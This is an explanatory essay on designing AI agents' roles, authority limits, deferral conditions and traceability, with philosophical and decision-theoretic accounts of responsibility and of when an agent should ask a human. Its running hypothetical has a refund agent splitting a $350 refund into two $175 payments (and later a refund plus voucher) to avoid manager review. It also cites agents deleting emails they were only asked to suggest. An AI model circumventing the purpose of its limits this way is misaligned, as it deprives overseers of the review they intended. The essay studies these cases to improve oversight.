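# Role Scope, Authority Limits and Deferral Conditions in AI Agent Design

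## Role, authority, deferral and traceability explained through one agent

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, whereas a chatbot only replies. Most current agents are built around a large language model. The model reads a request, picks an action such as looking up an order or sending a payment, reads the result, and repeats this until the job ends. People give agents work that they would otherwise do themselves or hand to an employee. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as handing over authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

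Anyone who sets up an agent settles four things, whether or not they write them down. Role scope is the agent's job, including whom the agent serves and what the job excludes. An authority limit is a restriction on what the agent may do within its role, such as a spending cap or a list of allowed actions. A deferral condition is a stated circumstance in which the agent must stop and pass the decision to a human. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct what the agent did, who authorized it and what information the agent acted on.

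Others have drawn up similar lists. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes a written policy for each agent that covers its purpose, authority, hand-offs to humans and logs, because these decisions tend to go unnoticed in prompts and software settings. Singapore's government framework for agents, announced in January 2026 in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, asks for limits on agents' powers and checkpoints that require human approval. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), a philosophical account, argues that a delegation should specify purposes, boundaries and escalation triggers, as well as "considerations", the reasons an agent should weigh when the rules don't settle what to do.

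### A shop agent with a $200 cap

A hypothetical online shop that sells camping gear uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent's role is limited to refunds on the shop's own orders, so a complaint about a tent from another shop falls outside it. It may refund up to $200 per action. It must ask a human when a refund would exceed that amount, when it suspects fraud, or when the shop's refund policy doesn't cover the case. It logs every step.

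The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts, which here is the shop. The customer is not the principal, even though the agent reads customers' messages and does much of what they ask. A provider builds the model or agent, and a deployer puts it to work. The AI company that trained the model is therefore a provider, and the shop is the deployer as well as the principal. At the shop, a designer wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the payment system, a manager set the $200 cap, and a clerk answers the agent's questions.

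A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its steps and applies permission checks. In the shop, it sits between the model and the payment system. AWS's *Agentic AI*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, describes the usual arrangement, in which the software gives the model a list of tools and runs it in a loop until a stopping point. Standing instructions, called a "system prompt", set out the model's role and goal. The shop's model might produce a request to refund $120 on a certain order. The harness compares $120 with the cap, forwards the request and logs it.

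Authority reaches the agent through a delegation chain, a sequence of grants from a human to an agent and on to further agents. The owner lets the manager set refund rules, the manager lets the agent pay refunds, and the agent might ask a second agent to inspect photographs of damage. Tomašev and colleagues worry that in a long chain, where each agent carries out any request that breaks no hard rule, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass to every agent below.

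A customer writes that a $350 tent arrived with a torn floor. The agent finds the order, sees that the policy grants full refunds for damaged goods, and sends two payments of $175. The harness compares each payment separately with the $200 limit and allows both, so the agent refunds $350 without the clerk reviewing the claim. The manager had chosen that limit because she wanted a person to review larger claims before the agent paid them.

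The agent did nothing forbidden under the literal wording, since the cap applies "per action" and it took two actions. The deferral condition doesn't prevent this either, because it uses the same amount as the cap and, on the same reading, also applies per action. Baum and colleagues describe the general pattern with an agent that manages a professor's calendar. The agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision, which the professor would never have wanted. That pattern takes a week and many small decisions to appear. The tent order is a much easier case to catch, because it involves only two payments and a running total per order would have been enough.

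Four parties might have to answer for the $350, and each has a truthful defense. The designer built the check the manager asked for. The manager set a cap but did not think of splitting. The clerk was at her desk, but nobody asked her anything. The provider supplied a general-purpose model and never saw the shop's refund rules.

### What the software lets through and what the shop allowed

An agent has permission to do whatever the software technically lets it do, but it has authorization only for what its principal has allowed, which may be less. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives two everyday examples. Access to a shared calendar does not give an agent the authority to cancel someone else's meeting, and access to a code repository does not give it authority over the passwords stored there. The refund agent had permission to make both payments. Whether it had authorization depends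 on whether the manager's rule should be read literally or according to its purpose.

An out-of-authorization action is one that an agent can take but its principal did not allow, whether or not it causes harm. In an example from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a woman asks her agent which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some itself. They turn out to be promotions and she loses nothing, but she had asked only for suggestions. Zhang and colleagues score finishing the task and staying within authorization separately, and agents overstepped in 19.2% of their test runs. In the tent example, too, if the floor really was torn, the customer got the right amount of money, but in a way the manager had meant to prevent.

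Older writing on computer security does not keep these words distinct. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, give "authorization" as another name for a permission. "Principal" is more confusing, because its legal and computing meanings differ. In agency law, the principal is the one for whom somebody else acts, according to the American Law Institute definition quoted by Zhang and colleagues. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder use the word for the entity inside a computer system that receives authorizations, "the unit of accountability". By that definition, the refund agent, which has its own login, would itself be a principal.

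Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is also the classic source for least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should hold only the permissions the job requires. Role-based access control makes this manageable in a large organization. An administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as accounts clerk, and then assigns people to the roles. While working, a person holds only the permissions of the roles they have switched on. NIST's *Role-Based Access Control*, a history from the US standards institute, credits David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn with the original formal model in 1992. In 1996, Sandhu and colleagues published a family of four models that added hierarchies of roles and constraints such as separation of duties, which can require two people in different roles to issue a check. They also distinguish authority from competence, since someone may be able to run several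 departments but be in charge of only one. The refund agent may well be competent to judge a $350 claim, but the manager kept that decision for a human.

Sandhu and colleagues left control over sequences of operations and duties (obligations to do something) out of their models, and the tent case needs both. They thought other mechanisms should add sequence control on top, and they set duties aside for further research. A list of permissions can record that the agent may pay $175, but it has no natural place for "unless it has just paid $175 on the same order" or "must ask the clerk". The shop could fall back on separation of duties and let the agent prepare refunds that only the clerk can release. That would stop the split payment, but the clerk would have to release every refund, even one for $12.

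Software can check whether a request falls within a permission. But much of an agent's authorization is written in ordinary sentences, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, are ambiguous and depend on context. "Ask when you suspect fraud" sets no level of suspicion. "Ask when the policy is silent" leaves the agent to decide whether a paragraph on damaged goods covers a tent chewed by the customer's dog. Yet the shop paid out the $350 under its one exact rule, because the $200 limit applied to payments and the manager cared about claims. A vaguer instruction, such as "a person should look at any large claim before we pay it", might have stopped the second payment if the model had followed it. The shop probably needs the limit in the harness and the reason for it in the instructions. Baum and colleagues use "considerations" to provide such reasons.

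An agent can misunderstand even a well-written instruction. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses "mandate" for the record of what a principal has authorized an agent to do, and warns that the agent may understand something different from what the principal meant. The principal also cannot inspect the agent's internal state directly, and sees only a trace of it, which can differ from the state.

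### Four ways of being responsible

"Who is responsible for the $350?" can mean at least four things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Slightly regrouped, its categories cover the senses relevant to the refund case: having caused something, having a duty, owing an explanation, and being liable or blameworthy.

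Causing is the loosest of them. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The model's choice of two payments passes this test, as do the manager's wording, the customer's message and the designer's check, which kept no running total. The clerk is the only person in the shop who did not help cause the result.

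Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, since it is neither a legal person nor, in their view, a moral agent. The refund agent's task was to pay refunds, but the duty to make sure a person reviewed large claims belonged to somebody at the shop. *What's my role?* (2024) lists ways in which this kind of responsibility fails: nobody assigns it, two people both have it, or nobody tells the person who has it. Split payments look like a case of the first, because the manager could reasonably expect the designer to think about loopholes, while the designer could reasonably expect the manager to say what the cap was for.

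Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what happened, and a person can have it without being to blame. Baum and colleagues describe two replies open to someone in the manager's position. She may justify what happened by arguing that the claim was sound and the payments were within what she wanted. Or she may excuse it by conceding that the cap should have covered totals but arguing that nobody could fairly have expected her to foresee the split. If neither reply holds up, she may be blamed. On this account, one person's answerability does not reduce another's, so the manager and the provider can each owe a full explanation of the same $350. Porter and colleagues require more before an event counts as someone's own doing. The person must have caused it, been able to choose otherwise and been able to foresee the result. Conditions like these raise the worry of "responsibility gaps",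 harms for which nobody seems to qualify as responsible.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate or be penalized for a harm, so it requires a harm. If the tent was torn, the shop owed the customer $350 anyway and has lost nothing, although someone still owes the manager an explanation. If the customer lied, the shop has lost $350, and the common-law test for negligence becomes relevant. It requires all of the following: a duty of care, a breach of it, and a harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. The law can also hold an employer liable for an employee's wrong when the employer was not at fault. Blame requires a person who fell short of a standard of care and had some control and knowledge at the time. Porter and colleagues warn that the nearest human tends to be blamed instead. At the shop, that is the clerk, who on these facts did nothing wrong and had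 no chance to intervene.

### What each component settles

Role scope defines what the agent is for and on whose behalf it acts. AWS's *Establish well-defined agent roles, responsibilities, and success criteria* recommends a written job description for every agent, with a named person who keeps it current. It derives the other controls from this description, because without a stated purpose a team tunes its safeguards to guesses. The tent refund was on the shop's own order, so it fell within the agent's role, and the shop is the principal. But the role covers a $350 refund as much as a $20 one, so it cannot by itself identify an overstep.

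The authority limit sets how far the agent may go. It reveals an overstep only in the unit it is written in, and a payment under the cap doesn't show that the cap is right. Arora and colleagues suggest sorting actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. This helps if a shop lists "refunds on one order totalling more than $200" as something to propose, because the limit then covers several smaller refunds on the same order. The paper also treats "keep trying" as a design decision to be made deliberately. An agent that is refused at $350 and has no instruction to stop may try other amounts until one is approved.

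A deferral condition specifies when a human decides. The idea is older than agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment. A deferral condition transfers a decision, and some of the responsibility for it, to a particular person, but only when the condition is triggered. On the day of the tent, the clerk was available but the decision never reached her, so it would be odd to hold her responsible for it.

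Traceability lets people establish what happened, as far as the record shows it. Baum and colleagues ask that a person be able to compare a whole run of actions with what the principal wanted. A million machine-readable justifications that no human can read would not meet this requirement. The shop's log might hold two unconnected lines of $175 each, or it might link both payments to one order, one claim and the version of the refund rules in force that day. The second log makes the split easy to see, but neither log gives anyone a duty they didn't already have.

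Small changes to the story show how the components work together. If the manager had written "per order" and the designer had coded "per payment", the designer would have the most to explain. If the instructions had said "never split a claim to stay under the cap" and the model had split it anyway, the provider would have to explain the model's behavior, and the designer would have to explain why a sentence was the only safeguard. In other versions, the agent asks and the clerk approves $350 without opening the photographs, or the manager reads a month of logs full of paired payments and leaves the cap as it was. The customer receives $350 in every version. To tell the versions apart, an investigator needs the rule as the manager wrote it, the check as the designer built it, a record of whether a question reached the clerk, and a log that connects them.

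## Philosophical arguments about who answers for an agent's actions

Everyone involved in the $350 refund has a truthful defense. If every defense succeeded, nobody would be responsible for money the shop lost through its agent. Matthias described this possibility in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*. Later philosophers have tried to show where he went wrong, or how to design systems that avoid the problem.

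### Why nobody might be responsible

Matthias begins with the rule people ordinarily apply to machines. An operator who uses a machine as its manual describes is responsible for the results, but if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. In his example, someone who burns down his own house with an ordinary candle is fully responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is, because a user doesn't expect a candle to explode. The manual matters because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do, and so can control it.

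His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or check what it will do in a particular case.
3. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
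4. Holding the maker or the operator responsible for those actions anyway would be unjust.

Matthias adds that society will not give such machines up, so the gap will widen.

Matthias spends most of his paper defending the claim about prediction. He argues that a programmer who writes every line can find and fix every error, but a neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error, so it has to make mistakes to improve. Matthias imagines an elevator system that learns the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted this wait.

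The refund agent isn't quite like the elevator, since a language model usually keeps the same weights from one order to the next. Still, nobody at the shop could have predicted from those weights that it would split a payment. Matthias's argument is weaker where he requires prediction of the particular act. In a footnote he dismisses statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance, as no help in assigning responsibility. That seems too quick. A restaurant that keeps chicken warm for hours is responsible when a diner falls ill, even though it couldn't predict which one would. In another footnote he concedes something similar, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without proper warnings.

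In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI produces too many responsible people, not a responsibility gap. He separates responsibility from blame. In his central case, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who has taken every reasonable care runs over a child. The driver is blameless, but Kiener thinks he must still answer for the death, because he caused it and because anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against collisions. On Kiener's account, these two conditions together are enough for "strict moral answerability", which is "strict" because it requires no fault. The driver's answer can be as short as telling the parents that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

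To support this, Kiener adapts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When someone fails to do what she had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who misses a trip to the beach today, for example, has reason to go tomorrow. The driver can't undo the death, but answering the parents is part of the next best thing, because dismissing the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would add disrespect to their loss. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of the case but admits that the argument is not conclusive. A skeptic could reply that the driver owes the parents honesty and sympathy without being responsible for anything. David Shoemaker, whom Kiener argues against, holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident reflects no judgment of his that he should now revise.

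If software drives the lorry, more people could be responsible for a crash. Engineers wrote the control algorithms, testers simulated rare conditions, and interface designers decided how many alerts the user would see. Porter and colleagues count anyone who contributed a necessary part as a cause. By that definition, nearly all of these people helped cause the crash, so responsibility has to depend mostly on who had an obligation to guard against crashes. The same applies to the shop. The customer's message helped cause the two payments, but the customer had no obligation to protect the shop's review procedure, whereas the manager and the designer arguably did.

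### Control through reasons and through a person

A different response to Matthias is to build systems over which people keep the control he thought they would lose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, took up this task for autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners had agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone whose job is to push a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

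Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly illustrates how a system can give right answers while following the wrong property. It turned out to be relying on the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and a husky in the snow would have fooled it.

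The refund agent fails in a similar way. Suppose the manager had set the $200 cap only because the payment company rejects larger transfers. Two payments of $175 would then have been a sensible way to pay a $350 claim. But she set the cap so that a person would look at large claims, and splitting the payment avoided that review. If the agent would have split the payment in either case, it was applying the cap without regard to her reason for setting it.

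The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (Sim and Choo, 2026) describes people trying out prototype agents meant to represent a patient's wishes once the patient can no longer decide. Participants asked whether the agent would make *their* decision or the *right* decision, which can differ. Tracking also doesn't guarantee good behavior. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and it does what he wants, on this account he has meaningful control of it and is culpable for the attack.

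Tracing builds on an older idea in the philosophy of responsibility, that a drunk driver who can no longer control the car is responsible because he chose earlier to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases involving many people and machines. At least one human who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognize that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

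The requirement that one person have both kinds of understanding is hard to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. Nobody in this example meets the requirement, and the two philosophers accept that a responsibility gap arguably follows. The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. The designer knew that the harness checks each payment separately but considered refund policy the manager's job. The manager accepted that job but believed the cap applied to whole claims. A ten-minute conversation might have closed this gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose roughly that remedy, because they want designers of these systems to plan the training and the division of duties along with the machine.

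### The person nearest the accident

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with limited control over a technological system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for an accident. This protects the system, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which can make the wings lose lift, or stall. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. French investigators listed several causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training, while American news headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus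 already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

Elish thinks this is more than ordinary scapegoating because the rules themselves place responsibility on the pilot. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and a US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. If the handover goes badly, the software has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only component that can have failed and gets the blame even if nobody intended to shift it.

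She does not claim that operators do nothing wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators did shut off the emergency pumps, but they had no instrument that directly showed how much cooling water was in the steam generators. Nor does the pattern appear in every accident. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on its manufacturer. Months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the software by the time the press reported those accidents. A handful of famous disasters can't show how common crumple zones are, so that question needs experiments on blame.

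The concept is still a reason for caution when adding a human approval step after an incident. Suppose the shop's owner responds to the tent order by making the clerk approve every large refund on a screen that shows an amount and a green button. The clerk now formally decides on each of these refunds with almost no information, and she will be on record as having approved the next bad one.

### The secretary agent and its normative agenda

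In their September 2026 account, Baum, Kiener and colleagues propose shifting much of the human principal's work from approving actions to setting terms before the agent acts and inspecting the results afterwards. In their example, the agent that manages the professor's calendar also sorts her messages and drafts her replies, handling dozens of items an hour. She would gain little from the agent if she approved every item, but if she reviewed only broad patterns, she would discover some harms after they had happened.

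The agent turns away students who need supervision, and it also forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever a correspondent has a decent reason to see it. Each forward looks harmless, but after half a dozen, the confidential work has circulated further than the professor's obligations allow. Baum and colleagues describe this as a failure to track "distal" reasons, the plans, values and standing commitments behind many separate actions. Similarly, a self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still ignore its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A human secretary learns these reasons from training and conversation. Nobody can rely on an AI agent to do the same, so the principal has to make them explicit.

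She does this in a document called a "normative agenda", which sets out purposes, authorization boundaries, considerations and escalation triggers. The purposes include which aim comes first when two conflict. The boundaries cover actions, tools, data and outside parties. The considerations record her values and commitments, for cases the rules leave open. The triggers might be the agent's own uncertainty, a new kind of situation or high stakes.

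Three of these correspond closely to role scope, authority limits and deferral conditions. Considerations don't correspond to any of the three, and they differ from rules because new facts can cancel them. For example, the professor's agent may decline interview requests from journalists, but it loses that permission if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. Baum and colleagues also include as a trigger any sign that a series of actions is drifting away from what the principal wants. The refund agent has no trigger of this kind, since all three of the shop's deferral conditions concern a single refund.

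The professor doesn't have to write such a document from scratch, which nobody could do. She is a supervisor, a colleague, a member of a university and a grant holder, and each role carries obligations she did not invent. Supervisors owe students their time, and members of the university must respect its confidentiality rules. Such defaults fill much of the agenda before she writes anything. (These roles are the principal's own positions in life, whereas role scope is the job she gives the agent.) Her roles also help with the question that tracking left open, because the agent should follow the reasons they give this particular person.

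The defaults cause trouble too. Two roles can conflict, as when a student urgently needs help on the day a funder expects a report, and the professor has to decide which comes first. She may also hold a default she never thought to write down, such as "supervision requests are not routine", and notice it only when she sees a week of refusals.

The professor must therefore be able to compare the record with the agenda. She can't tell from a log of correct timestamps whether her students are losing out. She needs a readable view of whole runs of actions and enough of the agent's reasoning for each one. Her revisions then have to reach the agent promptly, or the next run she inspects will still reflect the old agenda. The neglected student and the collaborator whose manuscript circulated also have a claim on the record. Each can demand an answer, and Baum and colleagues insist that this claim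 survives even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed.

### Who answers when something goes wrong

When a message causes harm, Baum and colleagues ask whether the principal's agenda was adequate to her role, and whether she inspected and revised it with care proportionate to the risk. They do not ask whether she foresaw that particular message, because she gave up that kind of foresight by delegating.

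Harm can occur even when she has done all of this. For example, a confidential draft might leak through an interaction that no earlier run had given her reason to expect. She is then answerable but not to blame, like the lorry driver, and she can meet her duty to answer by producing the agenda and the records of the agent's actions and her own inspections. If she left out something her role plainly required, or skipped the inspections, she is at fault, and blame is appropriate unless she has an excuse.

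The provider answers for the agent's action when the professor did her part and the system failed. The software might be unable to represent her agenda, for instance if it keeps "decline interviews" but drops the exception for collaborators, or it might represent the agenda correctly but the agent acts against it. The system also fails if even a diligent person couldn't read its record. Baum and colleagues concede that some of these cases will look like plain malfunctions with no clear fault.

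This assignment of responsibility would be harder to apply in a dispute than it looks, because an agenda is incomplete by design and its considerations call for judgment. If the agent forwards a manuscript it should have kept private, the provider can say the professor wrote a vague agenda, and the professor can say any competent agent would have understood her. Deciding between them requires a standard for how much an agent should infer from an incomplete instruction, and the account doesn't supply one.

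Both parties may also be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues regard this as a manageable question of which party to put demands to first. Kiener seems less confident in an earlier paper, which argues that the real challenge of AI responsibility is dealing with this abundance of answerable parties in practice. A collaborator who can approach two fully answerable parties may find that each refers her to the other.

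### Whether keeping an agenda is enough

Baum and colleagues argue that a person's roles oblige her to guard against certain harms, and that the agenda sets out what those roles require. For a principal running an agent, they say, guarding against those harms consists in specifying, monitoring and refining the agenda, so there is "no further thing the principal must do" in that role. Other parties still have their own duties, such as the provider's duty to ship a system that people can oversee.

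The natural test is an escalation that nobody receives. Suppose the professor has written a good agenda and inspects the results every Friday. On a Tuesday, while she is on a twelve-hour flight, the agent correctly stops to ask whether to send a manuscript to a journal's lawyers before a deadline. The deadline passes and her co-author loses a publication. Somebody should have been reachable, but writing the agenda and inspecting the results did not ensure that anyone was.

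Baum and colleagues could reply that doing this kind of oversight properly includes being reachable. They argue similarly about deployment: if no one can genuinely oversee a system, the duty to guard against harm requires the principal not to deploy it yet. That is a sensible requirement, but each addition makes the claim harder to refute and less informative. If keeping an agenda includes everything a careful principal would do, she has nothing further to do by definition. It is more useful to treat the agenda as the center of her duty and to add that she must also staff the hand-offs and be able to stop the agent. After a harm, she has more to do, such as asking recipients to delete the manuscript, as Gardner's "next best thing" would suggest.

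The work also demands a lot of the principal. Baum and colleagues admit that she will fail without time and tools, even if the software is well designed, and that her employer's policies may limit what she can put in the agenda.

They themselves raise the danger of an illusion of control. Agendas, inspection records and revision histories look like oversight even when nobody is overseeing anything, and an organization can produce them just to satisfy the regulator. They reply that their account makes this kind of empty compliance recognizable, because a real agenda contains reasons as well as rules, a real inspection looks at series of actions, and the principal stays answerable even if she filled in every form. They don't claim that this prevents the illusion. Recognizing it also depends on a check by someone who did not write the forms, and the people with standing to check, such as the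 student, may have neither the access nor the time.

### Does answerability without fault close the gap?

Part of the disagreement with Matthias is about what "responsible" means. At the start of his paper, he says it can mean either that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others may rightly resent, censure or praise her. He then requires control for both. Kiener, and later Baum and colleagues, agree that blame requires something like control but deny that answerability, the first meaning, does.

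Shoemaker objects that nobody can answer for a harm she had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues, following Kiener, reply by distinguishing two kinds of opportunity. The professor had no chance to stop the unforeseeable leak as it happened, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general, and taking such precautions is itself a way of responding to the reasons against leaks.

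This argument works only if she was obliged to guard against that type of harm, and whether she had an opportunity to do so depends on how broadly the type is defined. If it is "harm from my agent's correspondence", she had an opportunity to guard against nearly anything, but if it is "a leak through an automatic summary in a partner's calendar", she probably had none. Baum and colleagues use her role to define the type, which gives a fairly clear answer for confidentiality. When no existing role covers a harm, though, she could reply that she had no duty to guard against it, and if every other party can say the same, the responsibility gap returns.

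Where the account does apply, the professor has to show what precautions she took and whether she read the record, whereas on Shoemaker's view the collaborator whose draft leaked has nobody to question. Her answers may well reveal carelessness that would otherwise have stayed hidden. But if she was careful, the collaborator gets an explanation and nobody to blame, and Baum and colleagues leave compensation as a separate question. The account therefore doesn't close the gap for anyone who understands it as missing blame, though that gap may be worth leaving open. Matthias himself accepts that when a technician loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm through no fault of his own, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

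Moral luck, the way chance affects how we judge people, remains a worry. Two professors may write the same reasonable agenda, but only one receives the request that exposes its weakness. Baum and colleagues accept that their scheme only moves luck, from whether the agent happens to act well to whether the agenda happens to anticipate the cases that come up. They deny that this turns bad luck into fault, because the principal is answerable whatever cases arise, and a blameless failure to anticipate them counts as an excuse. In principle, this protects the unlucky professor from blame. But she still has to explain herself to an angry collaborator, and the accidents Elish describes suggest that the public does not always distinguish having to explain from being guilty.

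### The split refund under this scheme

Baum and colleagues restrict their account to cases with one human principal. They exclude cases where several people share oversight, where agents negotiate jointly, or where the principal is an institution, because their analysis of responsibility does not extend easily to them. This excludes any company that deploys an agent, including the shop, whose owner, manager, designer and clerk also divide oversight of the refund agent. The analysis can begin by treating the manager as the principal, but it is then unclear how the other three fit in.

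On that assumption, her agenda had a purpose, a boundary and some triggers, but no considerations. She never wrote down why the cap existed. An experienced human clerk would probably have known without being told that paying a large claim in two halves defeats a spending limit. The omission is therefore a failure of specification, but it is harder to say whether it was careless. Splitting payments to get under a limit is an old trick among employees, so a manager might have thought of it. But those employees usually have something to gain, and she had no reason to suspect the agent of that. It seems fair to excuse her the first time, provided she reads the log soon afterwards.

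Suppose she had written the reason down, but the designer had put only the number into the harness. Baum and colleagues would call this a failure to translate the agenda into the system, and they assign such failures to the provider. But the AI company never saw the agenda. The designer, who works for the shop, built the part that failed, so the shop is partly its own provider and has to answer in both roles.

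Kiener's two conditions concern harm, so they don't apply if the tent was torn. They are sufficient but not necessary, so the manager may still owe an explanation, but she would owe it to the owner, whose review procedure the agent bypassed. If the customer lied, the manager must answer to the owner even if she was careful. The clerk has nothing to answer for in either case.

Suppose the manager now changes the limit to $200 per order and adds that a person should look at any large claim. The agent then settles another $350 claim with a $175 refund and a $175 voucher. The manager will say that it ignored a reason she had put in writing, and the provider will say that she never mentioned vouchers. Her case is stronger than it was over the tent, because her instructions now state the purpose of the limit. It weakens if she had already seen vouchers used this way in the log and didn't change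 the wording.

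## Mathematical models of when an agent should ask a human

The shop's manager picked the $200 threshold by judgment. Baum and colleagues want every principal to write down escalation triggers but don't say where to set them. Decision theory offers a way to calculate a threshold. An agent considering an action can go ahead, refrain, or ask a human. Each option has an expected value, which is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities, and the agent should ask when asking has the highest expected value.

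### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very simple model of this choice to study whether a robot would leave its own off switch working. The robot can take an action without consulting anyone, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to get the human the best result, but only the human knows U.

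A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, while acting always yields U and switching off always yields 0. So waiting never does worse than the other two options, and it does strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never has negative expected value, since the robot learns from the human's reply whether U is above or below zero.

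Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and -20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 20 = -2, and refraining is worth 0. A perfect reviewer approves the good cases and blocks the rest, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The advantage of asking disappears if the robot already knows U. Asking a human who never makes mistakes is then no better than the robot's own best choice, and asking one who does can be worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't show the toddler an off switch. They also analyze a case in which the human makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, and the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution. In this case, the gain from asking grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's approval follows U. It shrinks as the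 human becomes more likely to overrule the robot's best guess, especially if that guess is strongly for or against the action.

Making a robot extremely unsure, so that it always asks, would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, describe setting the robot's uncertainty as a fine balance, because a robot that is too sure of itself and thinks the human irrational has less reason to defer.

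### A reviewer who misses things

The toddler's likely mistake is to stop a good trip, but reviewers also mistakenly approve harmful actions. The calculations below extend the off-switch game to a reviewer who can make both mistakes. They are illustrations with invented numbers and don't come from the papers.

Let d be the probability that the reviewer stops a harmful action, and assume for now that she approves every good one. In the gamble above, asking a perfect reviewer was worth 6. If nobody stops them, harmful actions lower the expected value by 0.4 × 20 = 8. She misses a fraction 1 - d of them, so asking is now worth 6 - 8(1 - d). This is 2 when d is 0.5 and 0 when d is 0.25. Below 0.25 it is negative, so the agent does better to refrain than to ask. At d = 0 she approves everything, so asking is worth -2, the same as acting.

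Interruptions also cost something. Write q for the probability that an action is harmful, L for the loss if it is, and c for the cost of interrupting the reviewer. Acting loses qL on average. Asking loses q(1 - d)L, from the harmful actions she misses, plus c. The difference is qdL - c, so asking beats acting when

qdL > c, or equivalently q > c / (dL).

For the refund agent, L is the amount it would pay on a false claim. Suppose each question costs the shop $7 in the clerk's time and the customer's wait. The table shows how the threshold changes as the clerk catches fewer false claims.

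| Clerk's catch rate (d) | On a $350 claim, ask if the chance of fraud exceeds | If 5% of claims are false, ask about refunds above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2% | $140 |
| 0.7 | 2.9% | $200 |
| 0.5 | 4% | $280 |
| 0.2 | 10% | $700 |

The manager's $200 cap would therefore be about right if one claim in twenty were false and the clerk caught 70% of the false ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether real reviewers do that well.

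A lower catch rate raises the threshold for asking, but it doesn't make acting safer. The rule compares asking only with acting, not with doing nothing. In the gamble, acting was already worse than doing nothing, and with a weak reviewer, asking was too. A shop with a careless clerk might do better to hold doubtful claims until someone else can review them, or to give the clerk more time per claim.

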